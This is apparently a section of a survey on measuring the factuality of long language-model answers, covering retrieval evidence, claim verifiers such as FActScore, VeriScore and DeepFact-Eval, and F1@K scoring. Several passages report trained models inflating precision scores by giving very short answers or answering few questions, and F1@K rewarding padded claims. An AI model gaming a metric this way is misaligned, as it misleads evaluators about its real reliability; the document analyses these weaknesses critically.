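Evidence can conflict even when it all comes from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) checked 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia against the rest of the encyclopedia. A program flagged 44 possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate may be higher because the program can miss contradictions. History articles had the highest rate, 17.7%, but the figures for single topics are rough because there were so few confirmed cases.

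An outdated source can make a false claim look true. In one case that Zhao and colleagues examined, a model with web search relied on an old bug report and wrote that Lamb Dynamic Lights, an add-on for the game Minecraft, did not work with version 0.5 of another add-on, Sodium. A verifier that found the same report would probably have accepted the claim, and could have rejected an up-to-date answer.

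Evidence goes out of date faster for some subjects than for others. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, stores each question as a program that looks up the current answer in professional data. Over three days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions. Saved pages would be useless for such questions, but they could be used for years to check claims about the Vietnam War. Looking up current answers as LiveSearch does requires a reliable data service, which few subjects in long-form benchmarks have.

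Sources can also be wrong from the start. The page that helped FaStfact reject the claim about smartphone growth also lists 2023 smartphone shipments as 43 billion, more than five for every person on Earth, while its own sales table lists 1.34 billion. If a model repeated the larger number, the verdict could depend on which part of the page the search selected.

### Search results change between runs

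Live search keeps evidence current, but it makes scores harder to reproduce. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark that uses the same search service as VeriScore, warns that identical queries may return different results on different dates. It therefore excludes anything published after 15 April 2026 and releases a saved copy of every search response. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) also recommends saving search responses, and running all the compared models within a short period.

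Saved search results let other researchers reproduce an old score exactly, but they are less useful for testing a new model. VeriScore uses claims as search queries, so a new model's answers produce new queries that have no saved results. WildHallucinations avoids this problem by saving pages for each subject instead of each claim, so the same pages can be used to check every model.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the search system can matter. Its model scored 0 to 8.2 points lower across six benchmarks when it used live search instead of a fixed set of stored documents. The model used search to write answers rather than check claims, so the effect on a verifier could be larger or smaller.

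Switching search tools changes the evidence more than repeating a query does. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to ordinary Google Search and to Gemini, and collected the AI Overviews that Google displays above its results. They compared the sources using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. The average similarity for each pair of tools was between 0.11 and 0.18, even though Google runs all three.

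Ordinary search also gave more consistent results than AI Overviews when the researchers repeated a query. This is mildly reassuring about VeriScore, which uses ordinary search results. A verifier that relies on a chatbot's built-in search may retrieve mostly different pages.

### Machine-written evidence

Some of the pages that a search finds were written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A program that detects machine-written text classified about 16% of the sources cited by these systems as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and the rate may differ for ordinary search snippets. Machine-written text may be accurate, but it can also contain the same kinds of errors that a factuality benchmark is meant to catch.

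Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as such pages spread. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten real web pages and gradually added 20 articles that a small model had written to rank well in search. By the end, the machine-written articles made up 67% of the pages but about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of answers based on these results hardly changed, staying close to 68% with a standard keyword search.

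Stable accuracy is only partly reassuring, because the model wrote each article by combining some of the original ten pages. Several results could therefore agree only because they copied the same source, and a verifier that treated them as independent confirmation would be too confident in the claim.

Yu and colleagues also tried articles with deliberate factual errors. With keyword search, these articles made up about 19% of the top results by the end, while a language model that ranked the results kept nearly all of them out. Accuracy with keyword search fell only slightly, to 66%, because the model that wrote the answers rarely cited the false articles. But that model could choose among its sources, whereas a verifier that accepts a claim based on one supporting passage has less protection, especially if the claim repeats the article's error.

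## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

A verifier decides whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim. The verifier whose verdicts match people's most often may not give the most accurate score. On ChatGPT's biographies, the verifier that Min and colleagues found best at judging single claims overestimated factual precision by 6.8 percentage points. A clearly worse one was off by only 0.4 points because its mistakes cancelled out.

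### What counts as support

VeriScore's verifier is a language model that receives a claim and up to ten search results. Song and colleagues prompt it with definitions of the labels, worked examples, and an instruction to consider whether each link leads to a trustworthy source.

The definitions treat a claim as a set of parts. For example, "The Tellin Bridge opened at Haldwick in 1887" has an event, a place and a year.

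- **Supported:** the results support every part and contradict none.
- **Contradicted:** a result contradicts at least one part, and no result supports that part. This would apply if the only opening year in the results were 1889.
- **Inconclusive:** the results say nothing about some part, or they disagree about it, as when one page gives 1887 and another 1889. The prompt also uses this label when it is unclear who or what the claim is about.

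For a claim c with parts p and a list of results E, the rule for support is

$$\text{supported}(c) \iff \forall p \in c\,\big[\,\exists e \in E\ \text{support}(e,p)\ \wedge\ \neg\exists e \in E\ \text{contradict}(e,p)\,\big]$$

The other two labels can overlap. If the results contradict the year in a claim and never mention the place, the claim fits both definitions. The overlap no longer matters in the final version of VeriScore, which merges both labels into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare.

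Song and colleagues tested four language models on the 320 claims that people had labelled. They had each model judge the claims with two labels and with three, then merged the three-label verdicts into two so that the results could be compared. Mixtral, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did slightly worse with three labels. GPT-4o did better, and its F1 on supported claims rose from 0.813 to 0.841, the highest of any model. A program that accepted every claim would score about 0.71, so even the best verifier was only moderately good. All four models had more trouble with unsupported claims, where the highest F1 was 0.758.

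To avoid the cost of a commercial model, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 13,403 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The trained model checks 10,000 claims in about two hours, and they report the same F1 of 0.841 for it.

### FActScore's four methods

FActScore's automatic version asks a simpler question. The prompt gives the claim followed by "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. With ChatGPT, which did not reveal its probabilities, the program looked for either word in the reply. Min and colleagues compared four methods:

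- **No context.** The model sees only the claim and has to rely on what it remembers.
- **Retrieval.** The model also sees five passages from the person's Wikipedia article, each up to 256 tokens long.
- **Nonparametric probability.** A different kind of model hides each token of the claim in turn and uses text from Wikipedia to estimate how likely that token is. The claim passes if the average probability is above 0.3.
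- **Combination.** A claim passes only if both retrieval and nonparametric probability accept it.

They ran the prompts on ChatGPT and on a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The table shows each method's error, which is the gap in percentage points between its score and the human score.

| Method | InstructGPT's biographies (human score 42.5%) | ChatGPT's biographies (58.3%) | PerplexityAI's biographies (71.5%) |
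|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no context | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA, combination | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no context | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT, combination | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Nonparametric probability alone | 14.8 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |

When ChatGPT was given no evidence, it accepted 90.1% of the claims in biographies it had written, although people found support for only 58.3%. Its bias toward accepting claims was almost as strong for biographies written by InstructGPT.

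Retrieval helped, but models could still ignore the retrieved passages. LLaMA labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported, probably because of his name, even though he is a Canadian architect according to Wikipedia. The method based on nonparametric probability labeled the claim as unsupported, so combining the two methods can help.

The wording of the question also affected the results. Min and colleagues tried turning each claim into an open question and comparing the answers, but, as with the question about Katherine Ryan's profession, two different answers could both be correct. With retrieved passages, the true-or-false prompt did better than open questions on all three sets of biographies.

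The FActScore paper's summary gives an error rate below 2%, but no single method achieved this on all three sets. The LLaMA combination did so for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and retrieval alone did so for PerplexityAI, but a researcher without human scores would not know which to choose. Min and colleagues recommend running both the LLaMA combination and ChatGPT with retrieval. The scores from these two methods had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. The methods are therefore much more reliable for ranking models than for measuring exact precision.

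The researchers also tried the method on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%. This error is similar to those on biographies, but ten summaries are too few to establish much.

### Why the better judge gave the worse score

A verifier's mistakes raise the score when it accepts unsupported claims and lower it when it rejects supported ones. The error in the score depends on the difference between the two counts, so equal numbers of each mistake cancel out.

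Min and colleagues measured the quality of single verdicts with F1 on unsupported claims. If G is the set of claims that people marked as unsupported and P is the set that the verifier did, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

Both kinds of mistake lower the result here. For the biographies written by ChatGPT, the published F1 values and scores are enough to estimate how many of each the two recommended methods made.

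| Per 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies | ChatGPT, retrieval | LLaMA, combination |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims accepted | 11 | 12 |
| Supported claims rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 15 | 24 |
| F1 on unsupported claims | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Error in the score | +6.8 points | +0.4 points |

The counts are approximate because F1 pools all the claims, while the score averages over biographies. By these counts, LLaMA was no better at catching unsupported claims, and its score was more accurate only because it wrongly rejected three times as many supported ones.

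Whether these errors balance out depends on the answers being checked. PerplexityAI's biographies contained more supported claims that could be wrongly rejected and fewer unsupported ones that could be wrongly accepted, and the same method underestimated their precision by 9.9 points. An accurate estimate of average precision for one model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will be accurate on another's. Anyone who wants to correct an answer, or to train a model on the verdicts, needs the verifier that judges individual claims more accurately.

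Min and colleagues also examined 30 mistakes by ChatGPT with retrieval. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. Often the verifier would have needed the whole article, for example to confirm that an actor was not in a particular film. Other passages distracted the model in 17% of cases, and it misread the right passage in only 3%. In the WildHallucinations audit, by contrast, misjudged evidence caused nearly as many wrong rejections as missing evidence did.

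### Small models trained to verify

Using a large model to check every claim is expensive, especially when the verdicts are used for training, which may require millions of them. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a model with 7 billion parameters trained only to decide whether a document supports a statement. Its training data consisted of 14,000 examples from ANLI, a dataset of difficult inference problems, and 21,000 examples that a much larger model wrote.

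Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared MiniCheck with 12 general-purpose models on statements from 14 datasets. Every statement came with its document, so the models only had to judge whether the evidence supported it, not search for evidence. The AggreFact group in the table covers 11 of the datasets, including news summaries and answers written from retrieved documents. SciFact contains scientific claims, CoverBench includes tables and other structured data, and Hover requires the verifier to combine several facts.

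| Verifier | AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with examples | 85.4% | 93.2% | 75.1% | 85.3% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with examples | 81.0% | 93.2% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 82.0% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| ClearCheck (8B) | 81.1% | 87.5% | 66.0% | 81.0% | 83.8% |

These are macro-F1 scores. MiniCheck did slightly better than a model ten times its size on AggreFact, but much worse on CoverBench. A small verifier is therefore a reasonable choice for biographies, where one sentence is usually enough to check a claim, but a riskier one for answers that draw on several sources.

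Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck to reduce this weakness. They had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another article. Repeating this produced statements that a verifier could confirm only by combining several articles. To create unsupported statements, they removed some of the articles or changed details. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data raised ClearCheck's score on CoverBench from 58.5% to 66.0%. ClearCheck was no more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but people can inspect the reasoning it writes.

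Large models also improved when their prompts included worked examples. Nine examples raised o1 from 85.4% to 88.7% and helped nearly every other model. Seo and colleagues point out that earlier studies had usually tested large models without examples, which made small trained verifiers look more competitive than they were.

Errors in the test data had a similar effect. MiniCheck ranked second among nine verifiers tested without examples before Seo and colleagues cleaned the labels, and fifth afterwards. To find bad labels, they ran four large models on 1,749 statements and selected those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three language-model judges then assessed the models' reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 cases that passed. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous statements, together about 16% of the collection.

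This procedure probably favours large models. People confirmed the corrections, so the new labels should be better. But nobody reviewed a wrong label if all four models agreed with it. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models are likely to make similar judgements.

This selection strongly affects the results on the ambiguous statements. Measured against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4% on them, while random guessing would score roughly 50%. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets handle ambiguity differently. A simpler explanation is that the team chose these statements because large models disagreed with their labels.

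### Checking the whole answer at once

Even with a small verifier, checking claims separately is slow. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 more model calls to check them. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the model calls with one.

VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence instead of each claim. It gives a model the full answer and all the resulting snippets, about 186 per answer, and the model lists the claims with a verdict for each. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for this task on claims and verdicts from VeriScore. The training was essential, because GPT-4o missed 71% of VeriScore's claims when prompted with three examples.

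VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict. It gave another 17.6% a different verdict and missed 15%. The two methods' scores for single answers correlated at 0.80. Averaging the scores for each of 12 models raised the correlation to 0.94, because many of the differences cancelled out.

The paper reports that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its average times per answer are 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore, a ratio of only 4.5, so the 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for single answers. Search costs fell by 39%.

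VeriFastScore and VeriScore gave different verdicts on about a fifth of the claims that both found, which makes VeriFastScore better suited to ranking models than to marking errors in one answer. Some of VeriFastScore's differing verdicts may be improvements, because its model takes the whole answer as input. For example, one passage described unpredictable weather in rainforests. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and rejected it. VeriFastScore correctly attributed the storms to the weather and accepted the claim. But the agreement figures cannot show which method is right more often, because they compare VeriFastScore with VeriScore rather than with people. A manual review of 401 claims from 21 answers found that VeriFastScore had not invented any, but had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

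### Skipping the claims a model is sure about

FaStfact saves money by not searching for every claim. The model that extracts a claim also labels it from memory as supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. Wan and colleagues accept this verdict without a search only if the label is one of the first three and the model is confident in it. They measure confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the label y, given the claim x:

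$$C = P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If C is below a set threshold, FaStfact searches the web and a verifier checks the claim against the pages it finds. The verifier can also label a claim unverifiable, which removes it from the score and corrects some mistakes from the extraction step.

A model may be confidently wrong, as ChatGPT was when it checked claims without evidence. The threshold should prevent many such mistakes, but it cannot catch an error made with high confidence. Annotators agreed with 92.9% of FaStfact's verdicts after the different kinds of unsupported claim were merged. On biographies, they agreed with 87.5%. These rates combine claims that FaStfact checked by searching with those it judged without a search, so they do not show how reliable the verdicts without a search were.

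FaStfact's overall score was only 1.2 points from the human score, but this too depends on errors cancelling out. The test answers came from five sources, and the average gap across them was about 7 points. FaStfact scored the biographies at 0.677, against a human score of 0.522, and answers to HelloBench's open-ended questions at 0.774, against a human score of 0.889. The score also depends on the number of claims extracted, so wrong verdicts may account for only part of these gaps. Still, relying too much on the model's memory about obscure people would explain FaStfact's overestimate on biographies.

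### Repeated searches and document-reading agents

Other verifiers can run several searches per claim. SAFE sends a series of Google queries about a claim before it judges the snippets. After each search, FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again, so it can stop early on easy claims. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, SAFE used about 49,600 tokens per answer, more than twice as many as VeriScore, although part of the difference comes from SAFE's extra steps for rewriting and filtering claims.

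On research reports, the additional searches helped SAFE only a little. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers, all using GPT-4.1, on DeepFact-Bench, whose labels experts had revised over several rounds. The second-to-last column in the table is an estimate based on the published precision and recall, rounded to the nearest five points.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
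|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | About 25% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 20% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | About 40% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 80% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | About 45% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 88.2% | About 40% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 25% | $1.16 |

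VeriScore and SAFE accepted few unsupported claims, but mainly because they rejected most claims, supported or not. GPT-Researcher accepted about nine claims in ten, apparently because it treated a document on the right topic as support. A larger search budget did not help. Only DeepFact-Eval, checking one claim at a time, did well on both supported and unsupported claims.

Verifiers that use snippets miss supported claims partly because their evidence is thin, but they may also lack context. VeriScore reads only a few sentences around a claim, while DeepFact-Eval reads the full report.

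The way Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts is another likely reason. Each test item is a whole sentence, but VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE check smaller claims, and a sentence failed if any of its claims did. This rule makes these verifiers look worse than they would under the kind of scoring they were designed for. The same rule put fine splitting at a disadvantage in the tests by Magomere and colleagues.

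DeepFact-Eval is accurate but uses about 517,000 input tokens to check one claim, even though a cheaper model summarises the documents. It runs up to two rounds of searching with five queries each and keeps as many as 40 sources. Grouping related claims lets them share evidence and cuts the cost by more than 80%. The grouped version recognises supported claims just as well but accepts nearly twice as many unsupported ones, which makes it a poor choice when the main aim is to find errors.

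DeepFact-Eval's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. It rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and fell to 72.5% with the open model Qwen3-32B.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets. Its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims from chatbot answers. After experts reviewed the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. In one case, according to SciFact's label, the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the underlying study had ruled out a link only for common variants of the gene. Such corrections are convincing, but reviewing only disagreements can only raise a verifier's estimated accuracy, because it misses cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed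 from 45% of the labels, and the labels had no written reasoning to help determine which were correct.

More reading may help less with everyday claims than with research reports. Song and colleagues read the full web pages for 15 claims that the search snippets had left inconclusive. They could confirm only one, about Google's Angular software, and two were too vague to check. Further searches on the other 12 found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive about the rest.

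## Turning verdicts into a score for a model

A benchmark has to combine thousands of verdicts on claims into one score per model. The simplest way is to average factual precision over the answers, as FActScore does. Min and colleagues warned that a model can raise this average by declining to answer or by stating fewer facts.

Precision alone can favour answers that say very little. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote biographies that averaged three words after training with FAITH, a method built around short questions. These had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 37.4%. The untrained model, whose biographies contained about 28 claims each, had 35.1%. Three words are too few for a biography, so a useful score also has to give credit for how much an answer contains.

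### Precision, recall and F1@K

The usual solution is F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

P is factual precision. R approximates factual recall and reaches its maximum once the answer has K supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer needs both to be high to score well. An answer with no supported claims gets 0.

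Suppose 11 of the 12 claims in answer A are supported, and 21 of the 30 in answer B.

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 20 | F1@20 | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (11 of 12) | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| B (21 of 30) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With the same two answers, B scores clearly higher than A at K = 20 and clearly lower at K = 10. The order flips between K = 14 and K = 15. Choosing K therefore means deciding how long a good answer should be.

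Substituting P and R into the formula makes the incentives easier to see:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + \max(S, K)}$$

As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, one more claim adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is supported. The expected score therefore rises if the new claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 20, any claim with a better than 34% chance of being supported would raise answer A's expected score. If answer A added eight claims and only four were supported, its precision would fall from 92% to 75%, but its F1@20 would rise from 0.69 to 0.75. Few readers would want eight claims with even odds of being supported added to an otherwise reliable answer. Once an answer has K supported claims, further claims help only if they raise its precision.

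### Choosing K

Published scores vary just as much with K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, scored 95.0% on LongFact at K = 64 and 66.4% at K = 178. Both scores fit answers with roughly 93 supported claims out of 103, which is more than enough for full recall at K = 64 but only about half of the 178 needed at the higher K. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same evaluation, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, which would fit answers with about 39 supported claims.

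Song and colleagues set K for each kind of prompt to the median number of claims in the answers of all 16 models they tested. K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for questions from two Reddit forums and 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared. This method avoids an arbitrary number and adapts K to the task. But about half the answers will have fewer than K claims, and these cannot reach full recall even if every claim is right.

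F1@K can greatly lower the scores of models that give short answers. Across six kinds of prompts, an older version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0% and a newer one averaged 43.5%. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences compared with 16. They acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and that it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

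Papers differ in which median they use for K. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims and describes this as following VeriScore, but Song and colleagues specify the median number of extracted claims. The choice affects scores considerably when many claims are unsupported. For example, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 scores 0.43 at K = 28 and 0.60 at K = 12.

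A median also depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K taken from five groups of models.

| Models used to set K | K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
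| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score fell by 0.11 from the first row to the last, even though its answers were the same. The five versions of FAITH gave very short answers, which pulled the median down to 5. By comparison, the best training method in the table never beat the untrained model by more than about 0.03.

Changing K did not alter the ranking, because the models that wrote full biographies all produced similar numbers of claims, but it did affect statistical significance. When only relevant claims earned credit, FactGRPO led the untrained model on biographies by 0.017 at K = 20. This was the only significant gain in the long-form tests, apart from FAITH's high precision on its very short answers. Adding one more training run to the group raised the median to 23, and at that K the gain was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues therefore kept K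 fixed, which makes the results within their study comparable with each other but not with those of studies that use a different K.

A fixed K can also make scores hard to interpret. FactAlign, another of the methods, was developed with K = 100, and Amatya and colleagues tested it on answers that averaged about 46 claims. An answer of that length would score only 0.63 even if every claim were supported. The trained model's F1@100 of 0.44 therefore looks poor, although 73% of its claims were supported.

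The order of averaging also affects the score. VeriScore computes F1@K for each answer and then averages the results. On biographies, Amatya and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.370 this way. Averaging its precision (0.351) and recall (0.472) before combining them would give 0.403. That difference of 0.033 is larger than the gain from any of the training methods.

### Why a count is a weak measure of recall

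F1@K measures how many supported claims an answer has, but not how important they are. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) illustrates this using a question about the planets of the solar system. An answer that leaves out that there are eight planets, which is what the user wanted to know, gets the same high precision and recall as one that leaves out that Venus is a planet. Similarly, an answer that says there are nine planets scores as well as one that swaps the positions of Earth and Venus.

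A single K also doesn't suit every prompt in a set. If K is 32, a model has to pad its answer to reach K on a question that needs five facts, while an answer to a broad question can contain 32 supported claims and still omit most of what matters. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls this kind of count a coarse and potentially unreliable heuristic. It proposes comparing answers with a collection of reference texts instead. In one version, a language model reads both and lists the information that the answer lacks.

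### FactRBench and its reference facts

To measure recall directly, a benchmark needs a list of facts that a good answer would include. FactRBench, from *VeriFact*, provides such lists for 1,096 prompts. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the model's answer covers.

FactBench supplies 649 of the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3.1-405B answered each one, and the researchers put every claim that passed verification on the reference list. The other 447 prompts are questions posted after January 2024 on Reddit forums about science, history, engineering and economics. Their reference facts come from answers by people, and each question needed at least two answers with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words. The lists average about 71 facts for FactBench prompts and 64 for Reddit prompts.

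The researchers removed questions with too many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could cover them all. The method therefore works only for questions with a reasonably limited range of answers.

| Model | Precision, FactBench prompts | Recall, FactBench prompts | Precision, Reddit prompts | Recall, Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o* | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
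| Gemini 1.5 Flash* | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B* | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |

The asterisks mark models whose recall on FactBench prompts may be inflated because some of the reference facts came from their own answers. *VeriFact* flags this problem, and the Reddit results suggest that it is serious. GPT-4o's recall was almost 16 points higher than Mistral-24B's on the FactBench prompts but a point lower on the Reddit prompts. Llama-3.1-405B also had higher recall than Mistral-123B only on the FactBench prompts, where its answers had supplied some of the reference facts. The two sets contain different questions, so inflation may not fully explain these differences, but the FactBench recall scores do not allow a fair comparison of these models.

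People's answers vary more than those of language models, and a list drawn from two or three human answers will include asides that a good answer could omit. The low recall on Reddit therefore does not mean that the models missed five sixths of what mattered. Both lists can also leave out relevant facts, and including those facts does not raise an answer's recall.

Even so, comparing an answer with reference facts can reveal omissions that precision does not measure. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama-3.1-70B replied that the country has no official language at the federal level but did not explain why. The answer had 100% precision and 34% recall. The reference list includes reasons, such as concerns about discrimination and civil rights.

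### Giving important facts more weight

A benchmark can weight reference facts so that asides count for less. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer each question and gives more weight to facts that more of the models mention. This is easy to automate, but it favours answers that resemble those of the chosen models, as FactRBench's lists also can.

In *Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer take the facts from retrieved documents instead. They search for documents about the prompt, have a language model extract facts from them, and merge near-duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of fact k is

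$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha\, \tilde{r}_k + \beta\, \tilde{s}_k$$

where r̃ is relevance, s̃ is salience, and α and β set the balance between them. The weighted recall of an answer is

$$R^w = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}_k \, \mathbb{1}[\,\text{the answer covers fact } k\,]}{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}$$

For example, suppose α and β are both 1 and there are three facts about the invented Tellin Bridge. Its opening year gets 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 2. The designer's name gets 4 for both, for an importance of 1.5. A repainting gets 2 for relevance and 1 for salience, for an importance of 0.25. An answer with the year and the designer has a weighted recall of 93%, while an answer with the designer and the repainting has a weighted recall of 47%. Both have an unweighted recall of 67%, since each includes two of the three facts.

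Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset of writing instructions. The table shows results for four of the models, with all facts weighted equally.

| Model | Biographies, precision / recall | LongFact, precision / recall | LongForm, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
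| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true of biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

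The absolute numbers also warrant caution. Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of only 8.0% for Llama-3.1-8B's biographies, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for the same model's biographies using a separate web search for each claim. Jafari and colleagues search once per prompt and check every claim against the documents they find, so a true claim fails if those documents do not mention it. The same documents supply the reference facts for recall, so precision and recall both measure overlap with one set of search results as much as factuality.

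The comparison of answer lengths is more convincing, because every model was checked against the same evidence. On LongFact, Gemini wrote about eight claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o-mini about five. With the extra claims, Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, but its precision was ten points lower. Under F1@K, those claims could have earned credit whether or not they matched a reference fact.

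Jafari and colleagues measured recall on the single most important fact, the top five and the full list. Models covered a few highly important facts fairly well but were less reliable on the rest. If this holds up, unweighted recall understates how useful answers are. However, the importance weights come from a language model, and Jafari and colleagues do not compare them with people's judgements of what matters.

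### Refusals and answers without claims

A refusal has no claims to check, and neither does an answer that contains only advice or vague remarks. Precision for either would be zero divided by zero, so the score is a matter of convention.

| Score | Refusal | Answer with no claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Left out of the average | Undefined in the formula |
| Strict score in WildHallucinations | 0 | 1, if the formula is read literally |
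| VeriScore's F1@K | 0 if it contains no supported claims | 0 |
| Precision in Amatya and colleagues' comparison | 0 if it contains no claims | 0 |

Leaving refusals out of the score can change a comparison considerably. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the biography prompts and InstructGPT 99.5%. Counting each refusal as zero would have lowered ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, roughly halving ChatGPT's lead.

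Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case on SimpleQA's short questions. A published model trained with a method called KnowRL scored 5.71%, up from 2.00% before training, but the score counted only the questions the model answered. The original model answered 449 of 500 questions and got nine right, while the trained model answered 35 and got two right.

For LongWiki, Bang and colleagues report the refusal rate separately and evaluate only the remaining answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.7% of the prompts and had an F1@32 of 51.0%, ahead of Mistral-Nemo, which refused none and scored 47.8%. Counting refusals as zero would lower Llama's score to about 39.5% and put it below Mistral-Nemo.

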